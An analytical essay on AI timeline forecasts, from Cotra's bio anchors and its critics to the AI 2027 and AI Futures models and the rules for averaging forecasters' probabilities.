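Alexander, who had meanwhile co-written *AI 2027*, reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He finds that Cotra was right about much of the structure. AI did improve mainly because companies built huge data centres, and her estimates of spending and prices were both close. But her median, in the 2050s, seemed to him about twenty years too late. He attributes this mainly to algorithms, which had become about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had assumed.

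His figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared a later version of the model with measurements from Epoch AI. Davidson built that version in 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, adding the effect of AI that can automate part of hardware and software research before AGI arrives. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

According to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the earlier forecasts. Those forecasts included a 1.3-fold gain from better algorithms, which leaves about 2.8-fold growth in computing power itself (3.6 divided by 1.3). Computing power actually grew 3.6-fold, coincidentally the same figure as the forecast for effective compute. The forecasts were too low partly because they left out the increasing length of training runs.

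A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. If compute grows constantly at one of these rates, the wait in years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only computing power corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
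| Algorithms at the image study's own rate | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten excess years. About four of the nine come from Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving time, and about five from the study itself, which measured progress on the wrong kind of task. The task was matching a 2012 image classifier, which was easy by 2019. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on a hard task, where researchers have many improvements left to find, than on an easy one.

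Crox's figures differ from Alexander's. Crox puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original settings of Davidson's model. The 2.5-fold figure is closer to Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, which multiply to about 2.4-fold. At 2.5-fold a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, so the 22 years in the table understate how slow long-run growth was in the original forecasts.

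Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones. That date comes from a calculation by Crox, which also changed a second input. The measured growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². The two changes together gave late 2028, and 2030 is the average over a central, a fast and a slow scenario. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data and considered anything from 1% to 10% possible. About half of the shift from 2040 to late 2028 therefore came from better measurements and half from a new guess.

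The calculation with twelve orders of magnitude uses one requirement instead of a distribution, and it ignores both any slowdown as money or chips run short and any speed-up from AI that helps with research. It also omits Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. In the medium-horizon example, algorithms that improve 3-fold a year would reach the thousandfold limit in 2026, and the budget would not cover the cost until 2044. Without the limit, it would do so in 2032. Cotra's limits, which ranged from a hundredfold to a hundred-thousandfold depending on the anchor, were judgements too. Alexander's claim that correcting the algorithm figure alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations holds only if the correction also removes the limits.

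Even the 3-fold figure depends on what counts as an algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts the gain from better learning algorithms in the narrow sense at probably less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, which is almost exactly Cotra's number. This excludes the one-time benefit of a well-tuned Transformer (the network design behind modern language models). The rest of the progress came from sources such as better data and methods that let models handle longer texts. Cotra's calculation should use the total, because a developer benefits from any saving in computation, but the total is harder to extrapolate because each source of savings may run out at a different time.

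### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method in 2021, in the same essay in which he declined to name years of his own. His central argument has four steps:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and a function that gives the computing power required at each level of knowledge.
2. People can plot available computing power and extend the line. Knowledge is much harder to measure, and about the function they know almost nothing.
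3. Ignorance of any one of these is enough to invalidate a forecast of the date.
4. A correct forecast of computing power therefore doesn't tell anyone when AGI will arrive.

His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and that AI would match people at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow, because nobody knew how to use that much computing power to create it.

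Cotra used her anchors to try to supply the missing function, but Yudkowsky argued that it cannot be derived from biology. A brain cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a computer chip can do billions of steps one after another. The brain also uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than physics requires. He thought a good enough designer could build a mind with much less computation than a brain uses, while a poor one might fail even with far more. If he is right, knowing how much computation the brain uses is little help in estimating how much the first AGI will need.

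The third step is the weak one, because ignorance can be partial. At growth of 3.6-fold a year, overestimating the required computation tenfold delays the forecast by less than two years, and at 10.7-fold by only one. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, which take 23 years to cover at the slower rate and about 13 at the faster. If the true requirement lies anywhere in that range, even very poor knowledge of it narrows the possible dates considerably. The range doesn't limit the date if AGI needs something that no amount of computation can provide, which was the possibility that concerned Yudkowsky most.

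Events partly support his argument. One badly estimated factor, the growth of knowledge, made the forecast date wrong, and he had called that factor hard to measure. But he also suspected that scaling up the GPT design with the training methods of the time would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what he imagined GPT-4 would be, and language models have kept improving far beyond GPT-3. By METR's measurements, the best of them could do tasks that take a person hours when Alexander wrote in February 2026, and their time horizon was about 40 hours by November. Developers have changed the training a good deal, so this is not a fair test of his prediction.

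Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast, with its median of 2050, fit the rule. He took this as a sign that a model with so many adjustable inputs will produce whatever number already seems reasonable.

### Bounds instead of dates

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the model's purpose. He agreed that transformative AI almost certainly wouldn't come from the kind of gigantic training run Cotra described. But he argued that by the time a developer could afford this brute-force method, somebody would probably have used it or a cheaper one. The model therefore gave a soft upper limit on the date, even if nobody ever built AI that way.

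He used it to decide which probabilities he could take seriously. For transformative AI by 2060, he could sympathise with any estimate from 25% to 75%. For transformative AI by 2036, he had little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 50%.

Karnofsky's reading of the forecast as an upper limit makes sense of the extreme anchors. The computation done by every animal in history is a poor guide to what AGI needs but a reasonable guess at the most it could need. Yudkowsky replied that a brute-force method sets an upper limit only if it would work. Cotra had considered treating the forecast as a limit and decided against it. Her method ignores cheaper routes to AI, which makes the date too late, but it also ignores obstacles such as regulation and missing data, which makes the date too early. She treated the result as a rough central estimate, so readers could fairly quote 2050 as her median.

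The faster growth since 2020 is consistent with an upper limit on the arrival date, since AGI in the early 2030s would come well before it. However, an early arrival cannot show that such a limit was well placed. The top of Karnofsky's range for 2036 was a firmer claim, and it has held up less well. When Alexander wrote in 2026, the dates under discussion ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so many informed people must by then have put the chance of AGI by 2036 above 50%.

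Karnofsky thought the coincidence with Platt's law proved little, because past forecasts don't follow the law closely, his own median was forty years away, and some people had used Cotra's analysis to reach medians of fifteen years or less. He also thought Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive if AGI was going to arrive within a few decades of those dates.

### One or two inputs that decide the answer

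The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism. He argued that the model, despite its length, depends mainly on the assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law. If it does, there will eventually be enough computation to meet any requirement, however absurd. He also said that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. He praised Cotra for being open about where she had spent her time, but thought she had spent it on the wrong things.

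Events have supported this objection more clearly than any other. The model has dozens of inputs, but its forecast did turn out to depend on one or two, and the input nostalgebraist gave as a second example was the one that proved wrong. Alexander points out that nostalgebraist's main target mattered little, since AGI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research identified the same weakness in 2022. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and he called the model overconfident because it used single fixed values for important growth rates. Using a range for each rate would have given early dates more probability. For example, a forecaster who in 2020 saw a one-in-four chance of tenfold growth every year would have had to give at least the same chance to growth of twelve orders of magnitude by 2032, whereas Cotra's model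 gave it about 10%.

Judgement can easily enter such a model unlabelled, as it did in Hobbhahn's own version. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* explains that he adjusted the anchors' weights to allow for pandemics, wars and other things outside the model, so he told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. A weight of 30% on an anchor normally represents how plausible it is that AGI needs that much computation. In his version it also reflects the chance of events such as war, so readers can't tell how much of it reflects each.

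### Alexander's verdict and the replies

Alexander's assessment is largely favourable to Cotra. He thinks that one wrong input ruined otherwise excellent work, and that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified it in time. He defends the strange anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out, so that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result. He also finds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. The one break he sees, a faster rise in time horizons from 2024, came from letting models reason for longer before they answer, and he considers it too small to count.

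Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with a related argument. If deep learning was not going to produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better method before then, so AGI should arrive sooner whether or not deep learning worked quickly. Alexander thinks this was basically right, though so far deep learning itself has moved faster than Cotra expected.

One critic replied that the extra reasoning was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of its improvement therefore came from something Cotra's model didn't measure. The critic also rejected the defence of the anchors, arguing that a method that produces two absurd estimates gives little reason to trust the estimates between them, even if the absurd ones cancel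 out.

The objection about reasoning is fair. Cotra's model tracks the computation used in training, so it includes gains from computation used while answering only if someone counts them as better algorithms. The objection to the anchors is weaker, since Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight, and a very high estimate is useful as an upper limit.

One commenter suggested that Cotra might have started with a date that fitted a shared sense of what sounded reasonable. If she had used the correct figure for algorithmic progress, she might then have adjusted other inputs to keep the date near 2050. Alexander answered that she had little freedom with this input, because only one suitable study existed. The commenter pointed to Cotra's 2022 update, which brought her median forward to 2040 through about five changes to the model. None of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic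 progress, so she could have defended an earlier date in 2020 by changing other inputs.

This shows that the model allowed a wide range of answers, not that Cotra worked backwards from a date. The commenter found that suspicion worryingly hard to test. Kokotajlo recalls going through her spreadsheet at the time, replacing each input with the value he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked him why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

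## From a model's output to a forecaster's own estimate

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, publishes two estimates for the same question: its model's output, calculated from a forecaster's inputs, and that forecaster's all-things-considered estimate, which also reflects what the model leaves out. The two have differed by as little as one month and as much as almost two years.

People who build a model have a simple reason not to adopt its answer. The answer holds only if the model is roughly right, and its builders usually know several ways in which it might not be. If *w* is the chance that the model is badly wrong, then

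own probability = (1 − w) × the model's probability + w × the probability if the model is wrong.

Only one of the three numbers on the right comes from the model. The forecaster has to judge the other two. The AI Futures Project's forecasters don't state those two numbers and instead give the final figure directly.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The group's first published timelines model came out with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used it in *Timelines Forecast* to predict when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and is cheap enough that 5% of the company's computing budget pays for 30 copies per human engineer. This milestone is somewhat harder to reach than Automated Coder.

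The simpler of the model's two variants extends METR's trend, using the 80% time horizon. These are its main inputs:

| Input | Central value | 80% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | None | Measured by METR |
| Horizon required (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | Judged |
| Horizon required (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years | Judged |
| Time for the next doubling | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | Judged, from measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
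| Making the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months | Judged, with past price falls as a guide |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months | Judged |

The forecasters also had to choose a curve. Lifland gave 45% to steady doubling, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a curve that slows down. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. If a working year is 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's requirement is ten doublings away from 15 minutes and Lifland's a little over sixteen, which gives these waits:

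| Horizon required | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

On the accelerating curve, two estimates of the requirement that differ 80-fold give waits less than eight months apart. The simulation then shortened the wait, on the assumption that AI would speed up AI research, and added the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027.

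The second variant starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and the date when AI will do about as well on it as the best human. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between scoring well on a benchmark and doing the job. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran this variant with their own inputs. The table gives everyone's median for each gap, in months of progress at the pace of 2024, and then the results:

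| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| **Model's median date** | December 2028 | 2027 | January 2032 |
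| **Forecaster's own median** | 2030 | 2028 | November 2033 |

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range of dates for the benchmark, so the three-year difference between their results comes mainly from their estimates for the gaps. Schwarz writes in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that they disagreed most about working without tests. He argues that if a task takes a person six months, building an AI to do it is unlikely to take researchers much less time, because they need about six months to produce examples or check the results.

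All three adjustments made the date later. Lifland thought that anything missing from the model was more likely to delay the date than bring it forward. But the "everything else" row already allowed for unknown difficulties, so he allowed for them both inside the model and outside it. The first allowance may cover obstacles to AI and the second mistakes by the modellers, but the forecast doesn't separate the two.

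Schwarz describes FutureSearch's adjustment as about a year, although the two dates are 22 months apart. FutureSearch made the adjustment because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and leading companies might stumble or prioritize something else. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumes no government slowdown and no serious disruption of supply chains. Part of FutureSearch's adjustment therefore comes from dropping these assumptions, and shouldn't count as a correction to the model.

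### titotal's critique and the reply

The most thorough criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied at length six months later in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's main target was the accelerating curve. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the waits are 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Even an endless series of them adds up to only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date wherever it starts. A Reddit user tried setting the current horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The simulation still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder, with mid-2026 as the most likely date.

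Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling, because on this curve the difficulty of a doubling depends on the horizon already reached. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so under their rule the first doubling from there would take 16 years, and the horizon would take more than 160 years to become infinite. This answers the nanosecond test, but it is not evidence that real progress follows the curve.

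titotal found little such evidence in the original write-up. One argument was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes the measured trend look faster than the real one, and Lifland dropped the argument. Another was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually outrun any exponential. The write-up had been hesitant about this. In the reply Lifland agreed that his thinking had been underdeveloped, then endorsed the argument and said he should have given the accelerating curve more than 45%. Even if he is right about the distant future, a forecast for the next few years depends on when the acceleration starts, and the argument leaves that open.

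The next objection was that the model described the past badly. When titotal ran the simulation backwards from 2025, AI progress in 2025 came out 66% faster than in 2022, purely because of AI's own contribution to research. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. The accelerating curve also did not fit METR's earlier measurements.

This turned out to be a programming mistake. The simulation had to fill in AI's speed-up of research between a current value of 1.1 and the 8.5 that Lifland expected from a superhuman coder. He had meant to interpolate the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, but the code interpolated the speed-up itself. Halfway to the milestone, the two methods give

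intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

The correction alone moved the median nine months later. That correction, fixes for problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the AI Futures Project's own fixes together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected accelerating curve fits the past well, but the group attributes this partly to luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication.

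titotal also complained that two inputs had no range: the starting horizon, and the 10% by which doublings shorten. The second has a large effect. With Lifland's ten-year requirement, and before counting any help from AI, the wait is 51 months if each doubling is 5% quicker than the last, 37 months at 10% and 28 months at 15%. Lifland had already given this input a range in an update of May 2025. He expected a range for the starting horizon to matter little, and the arithmetic supports him, because halving the horizon costs only one extra doubling.

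The last objection to this variant was that more than one curve could arguably fit the data. METR had 11 data points at the time, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some.

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 model, accelerating curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
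| The pace of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog. They disagreed with titotal about what to do next. Arguing that precise dates would only make people overconfident, titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that people rely on timelines even when they refuse to state them. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to guess how long the degree will be useful, even if they never put a number on it. That is a good reason to have an estimate, but not a reason to take it from any particular one of the six curves.

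For the second variant, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best human in 2026. titotal read the code and found that the simulation never used this result. It instead used ranges chosen by the forecasters, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called the write-up's account of this false, then withdrew the charge because a table in the write-up did list the ranges. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the fitted curve had informed their choice. They clarified the text, left RE-Bench out of their next model, and added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

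### The AI Futures Model

The next model, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced at the end of December, replaced both variants. It simulates AI development from 2012 onwards in a loop:

1. Computing power and the number of human researchers grow along projected paths.
2. Together with better software, they determine the effective compute of the leading AI.
3. A curve based on METR's measurements converts effective compute into a time horizon, and Automated Coder arrives at the horizon the forecaster has chosen.
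4. As AI takes over coding, and later the choice of experiments, software improves faster, which raises effective compute further.

By the group's own account, data support only some of the inputs, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The new model kept the accelerating curve, with a factor for how much effective compute growth each doubling of the horizon needs relative to the one before. To discipline his guess at this factor, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be without looking at the factor his answers implied. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave 0.93, and comparing the latter with the step from one year to four years gave 0.7. The horizon becomes infinite after about 14 times the effective compute growth of the first doubling if the factor is 0.93, and after about three times if it is 0.7.

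He settled on 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted the past badly and looked too aggressive compared with other trends. Those are reasonable grounds, but he was no longer blind when he chose between his two blind estimates, so his sense of a sensible date could easily have influenced the choice.

The new model's date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one's. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, which moved the date more than all the new evidence since April did. A reader who had adopted the April dates would have been several years too early by the same modellers' estimate eight months later, which is probably the best reason not to adopt a model's output as one's own estimate.

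Lifland used his judgement to adjust the new model's output, moving its median for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo, by contrast, mostly deferred to the model. His intuition was that Automated Coder was no more than five years away, and the model's estimate was longer, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong. He didn't trust the model much either, but he trusted no other single method more.

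Three months later the AI Futures Project changed the inputs. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. These changes, together with new METR data and Kokotajlo's shorter required horizon, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In August 2026 the group added two more ways to set the effective compute required for Automated Coder. In one, the forecaster enters today's coding uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates when AI alone could do all the coding. The other extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model mixes the results.

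Forecasters also use judgement to adjust the inputs before the calculation starts. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but Lifland and colleagues entered a rate of five- to sevenfold because they expected a slowdown. A forecaster who lowers an input for one reason and then lowers the output for the same reason counts that reason twice.

### Eight inputs instead of 33

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the AI Futures Model had become too complicated to understand or trust. In February 2026 Kwa spent about 15 hours building an alternative with eight inputs instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes it.

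The quantity it predicts is *f*, the share of AI research and development that AI can do. People work only on the remaining share, 1 − f, so their labour goes 1/(1 − f) times as far. At 50% automation they get twice as much done, and at 99% a hundred times as much. Software efficiency *S* then grows at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),

where *L* is human labour and *C* is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. As effective compute (C × S) grows, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it, which raises *S* faster still.

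Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses, taken from other timelines models and from asking around. In the model, raising automation from 50% to 73% requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Continuing the same curve from 50% to 99% requires between about a thousand and 240 million times as much. At the model's starting growth rate of 13-fold a year (5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from computing power), reaching 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, not counting any speedup from automation.

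The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa changed the inputs one at a time and found that only the rate of automation and β matter much. Kwa had not thought much about the input values and gives the exact date little weight.

Changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs could move its date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This input was the factor Lifland had tried to estimate blind, and it developed from the fixed 10% that titotal had criticised. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the factor precisely, and expected direct measures such as uplift to give narrower ranges. Six months later, Lifland and colleagues gave disagreement over the shape of the horizon trend as one reason for adding their new methods, and put most weight on uplift. An adjustment of eighteen months is small compared with a range of 21 years, and a forecaster could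 cancel it by guessing that one factor slightly differently.

Kwa's similar date is only modest support for the larger AI Futures Model, because Kwa started from that model and borrowed some of its assumptions, and because 99% automation is not the same milestone as Automated Coder. But Kwa also made some deliberately conservative assumptions, such as ruling out accelerating horizons and full automation, and still got 2032, which shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on those features. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it down. No model of this kind gives the probability of a stall, so forecasters have to add it themselves.

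### The adjustments one by one

By August 2026 Lifland had two main reasons for expecting Automated Coder later than his model's output implied. One was that the model might have limitations and mistakes he didn't know about. When the April 2025 model's output was December 2028, he had kept his own estimate at 2030, and he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked closer to the truth. He wanted to adjust the new model's date later too, but by less, because that model was better tested.

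Nobody has yet built a superhuman coder, so Lifland was checking his old estimate against his newer beliefs rather than against events, and December 2028 could still prove right. The other April variant provides better evidence, though only from a single case, that large errors happen: corrections moved its date by 27 months. Errors can also go in the other direction, as when better measurements moved the date from Davidson's compute-centric model several years earlier.

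One general reason to expect the later side to be longer is that computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, as the AI Futures Project noted in a reply to a reader. A given shortfall in progress would therefore take longer to make up in the 2030s than now. This justifies a long right tail and some shift of the median, but it doesn't establish how many months that shift should be.

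Lifland's phrase "less than last time" also doesn't quite match the figures. His first adjustment was about eighteen months, if 2030 means the middle of that year. His December 2025 adjustment, made when he first promised a smaller correction, was also about eighteen months. He may have meant that it was a smaller share of the model's waiting time, about 30% compared with 40%, or that it also covered his second reason.

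The second reason was data. The model assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland acknowledged that data could hold AI back more or less than the model assumes, and guessed that modelling it properly would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where AI-generated data is a poor substitute.

Halstead's adjustments are easier to examine because he gave probabilities. Besides cutting the model's 70% by January 2030 to 60%, he cut its figure of nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%. He listed four considerations:

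| What the model leaves out or gets roughly | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments may already match human experts' | Earlier |
| Unreliable judgement or poor alignment may come to limit how useful AI is | Later |
| Gains from training may exceed the trend in 2026, and spending forecasts date from December | Earlier |
| Unknown unknowns | Later |

The first consideration rests on preliminary results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group. As Halstead noted, the model already includes part of the second, because AI's unreliability has been lowering measured uplift all along. The second would justify a later date only if reliability improves more slowly than technical skill from here on. With two considerations on each side and no weights, the list doesn't determine the direction of the change, let alone its size. He concluded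 only that the model felt too confident.

The formula for *w* shows what he would have to believe. Suppose he gives a 20% chance to the model being badly wrong, and in that case a 20% chance of Automated Coder by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Then

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80,

which are exactly his figures. Other combinations work too, but *w* has to be at least 14%. Below that, even a zero chance of arrival by 2030 in the bad case could not bring 70% down to 60%. A one-in-five chance of serious error is modest for a model whose predecessor needed such large corrections, so his cuts are easy to defend. They are also less alike than they look. The first raises the chance of still waiting by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the second doubles it, from 10% to 20%.

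For the time from Automated Coder to AGI, Halstead wrote his adjustment as a rule. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, which should rule out many very slow transitions. He therefore gave the transition in each simulated run a maximum length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. An eight-year transition would have a 25% chance of being cut to two years and a 25% chance of being cut to five, and would otherwise stay the same. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for research steps that must happen in sequence. The numbers are guesses, but the rule is more useful than a judgement that the model "feels too confident", because anyone who disagrees with the numbers can replace them and run the simulation again.

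Lifland also shortens his estimate of this later stage, for the same reason. In January 2026 his median for Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier, even though he adds time for unknown errors.

Kokotajlo made the smallest change to the model's distribution. He narrowed it slightly because the three methods agreed, and moved it one month earlier, which put his median in November 2027. He based the shift on comparing actual events with *AI 2027*. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, five or six months before the model's median. Moving by one month amounts to giving this comparison a weight of about a fifth, though he stated no weight. He also considered a pace of 60%, which would put Automated Coder in early 2028 and would have moved his median later.

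### Agreement between methods

Estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizon gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, because he had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give.

How much the agreement should count depends on how likely it was to happen by chance. Suppose each method was equally likely to give any date in a four-year period, independently of the others. Three such dates would fall within six months of one another only about 4% of the time, so agreement that close would be hard to dismiss as chance.

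But these methods are not independent. Each sets the effective compute needed for Automated Coder, and the same model then turns that figure into a date, using the same projections of computing power and the same account of how AI speeds up research. If those projections are too high, all three dates will be too early. The same person also chose the inputs for each method. Someone who already expects Automated Coder around the end of 2027 will tend to find values for uplift, revenue and time horizon plausible if they are consistent with full automation being that close. The three dates would then agree even if that expectation were wrong.

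The group's rule of choosing inputs before looking at the results, which Lifland broke once, stops people from adjusting an input until the date looks right. The rule is less effective for people who have worked with a model for months and know which way each input moves the date. After the April 2025 forecast, Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned inputs towards his existing beliefs to some extent, though unintentionally. That forecast's model also changed beliefs, and was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his own median from 2027 to 2028.

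In one earlier case the group used a stronger version of the safeguard. To check the corrected April model against the past, it collected six people's estimates of how much older AI systems had sped up research, and averaged them before looking at the model's output. Four of the six were people other than Lifland and Kokotajlo, so the fit depended less on what the modellers hoped to see.

The August results suggest that the choice of forecaster matters more than the choice of method. Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, but the three forecasters' own medians spanned 26 months, even though they used the same model and had read the same evidence.

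## Combining several forecasts into one

The usual way to combine several published probabilities for AGI into one number is to average them. The AI Futures Project's forecasters do this within their model when they combine three methods. Averaging requires choosing a rule and a weight for each forecast. It also requires assuming that the forecasts are separate opinions about the same event, which is rarely true of AGI forecasts.

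### Two averaging rules

The weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

The geometric mean of odds uses odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It raises each forecast's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, where each forecast's odds are p/(1 − p).

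The pooled probability is then o/(1 + o).

Epoch AI's review of published timelines lists a probability of 11% by 2050 for Davidson's semi-informative priors and 60% for Samotsvety. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 35.5%. The geometric mean of the odds is √(0.124 × 1.5) ≈ 0.43, which converts to a probability of 0.43/1.43, or about 30%.

The two rules differ most when one of the forecasts is extreme:

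| First forecast | Second forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes if a forecaster gives 0.01% instead of 1%, though the lower figure is a claim to know far more. The geometric mean gives that difference much more weight, but it also lets one overconfident forecaster pull the result close to zero.

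The arithmetic mean is the right rule when exactly one of several models is correct and nobody knows which. Each model's weight is then the probability that it is correct, and the formula follows from ordinary probability theory. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this case and adds that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't sum to 1. Suppose three forecasters divide the future into the years before 2030, the years from 2030 to 2050, and everything later, including never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, every period should get a third, as it does with the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives each period 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

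Applying the geometric mean to the cumulative curve avoids the missing 3% but creates another oddity. The pooled chance is 32.5% by 2030 and 67.5% by 2050, so the period between those dates gets 35% only because of its position.

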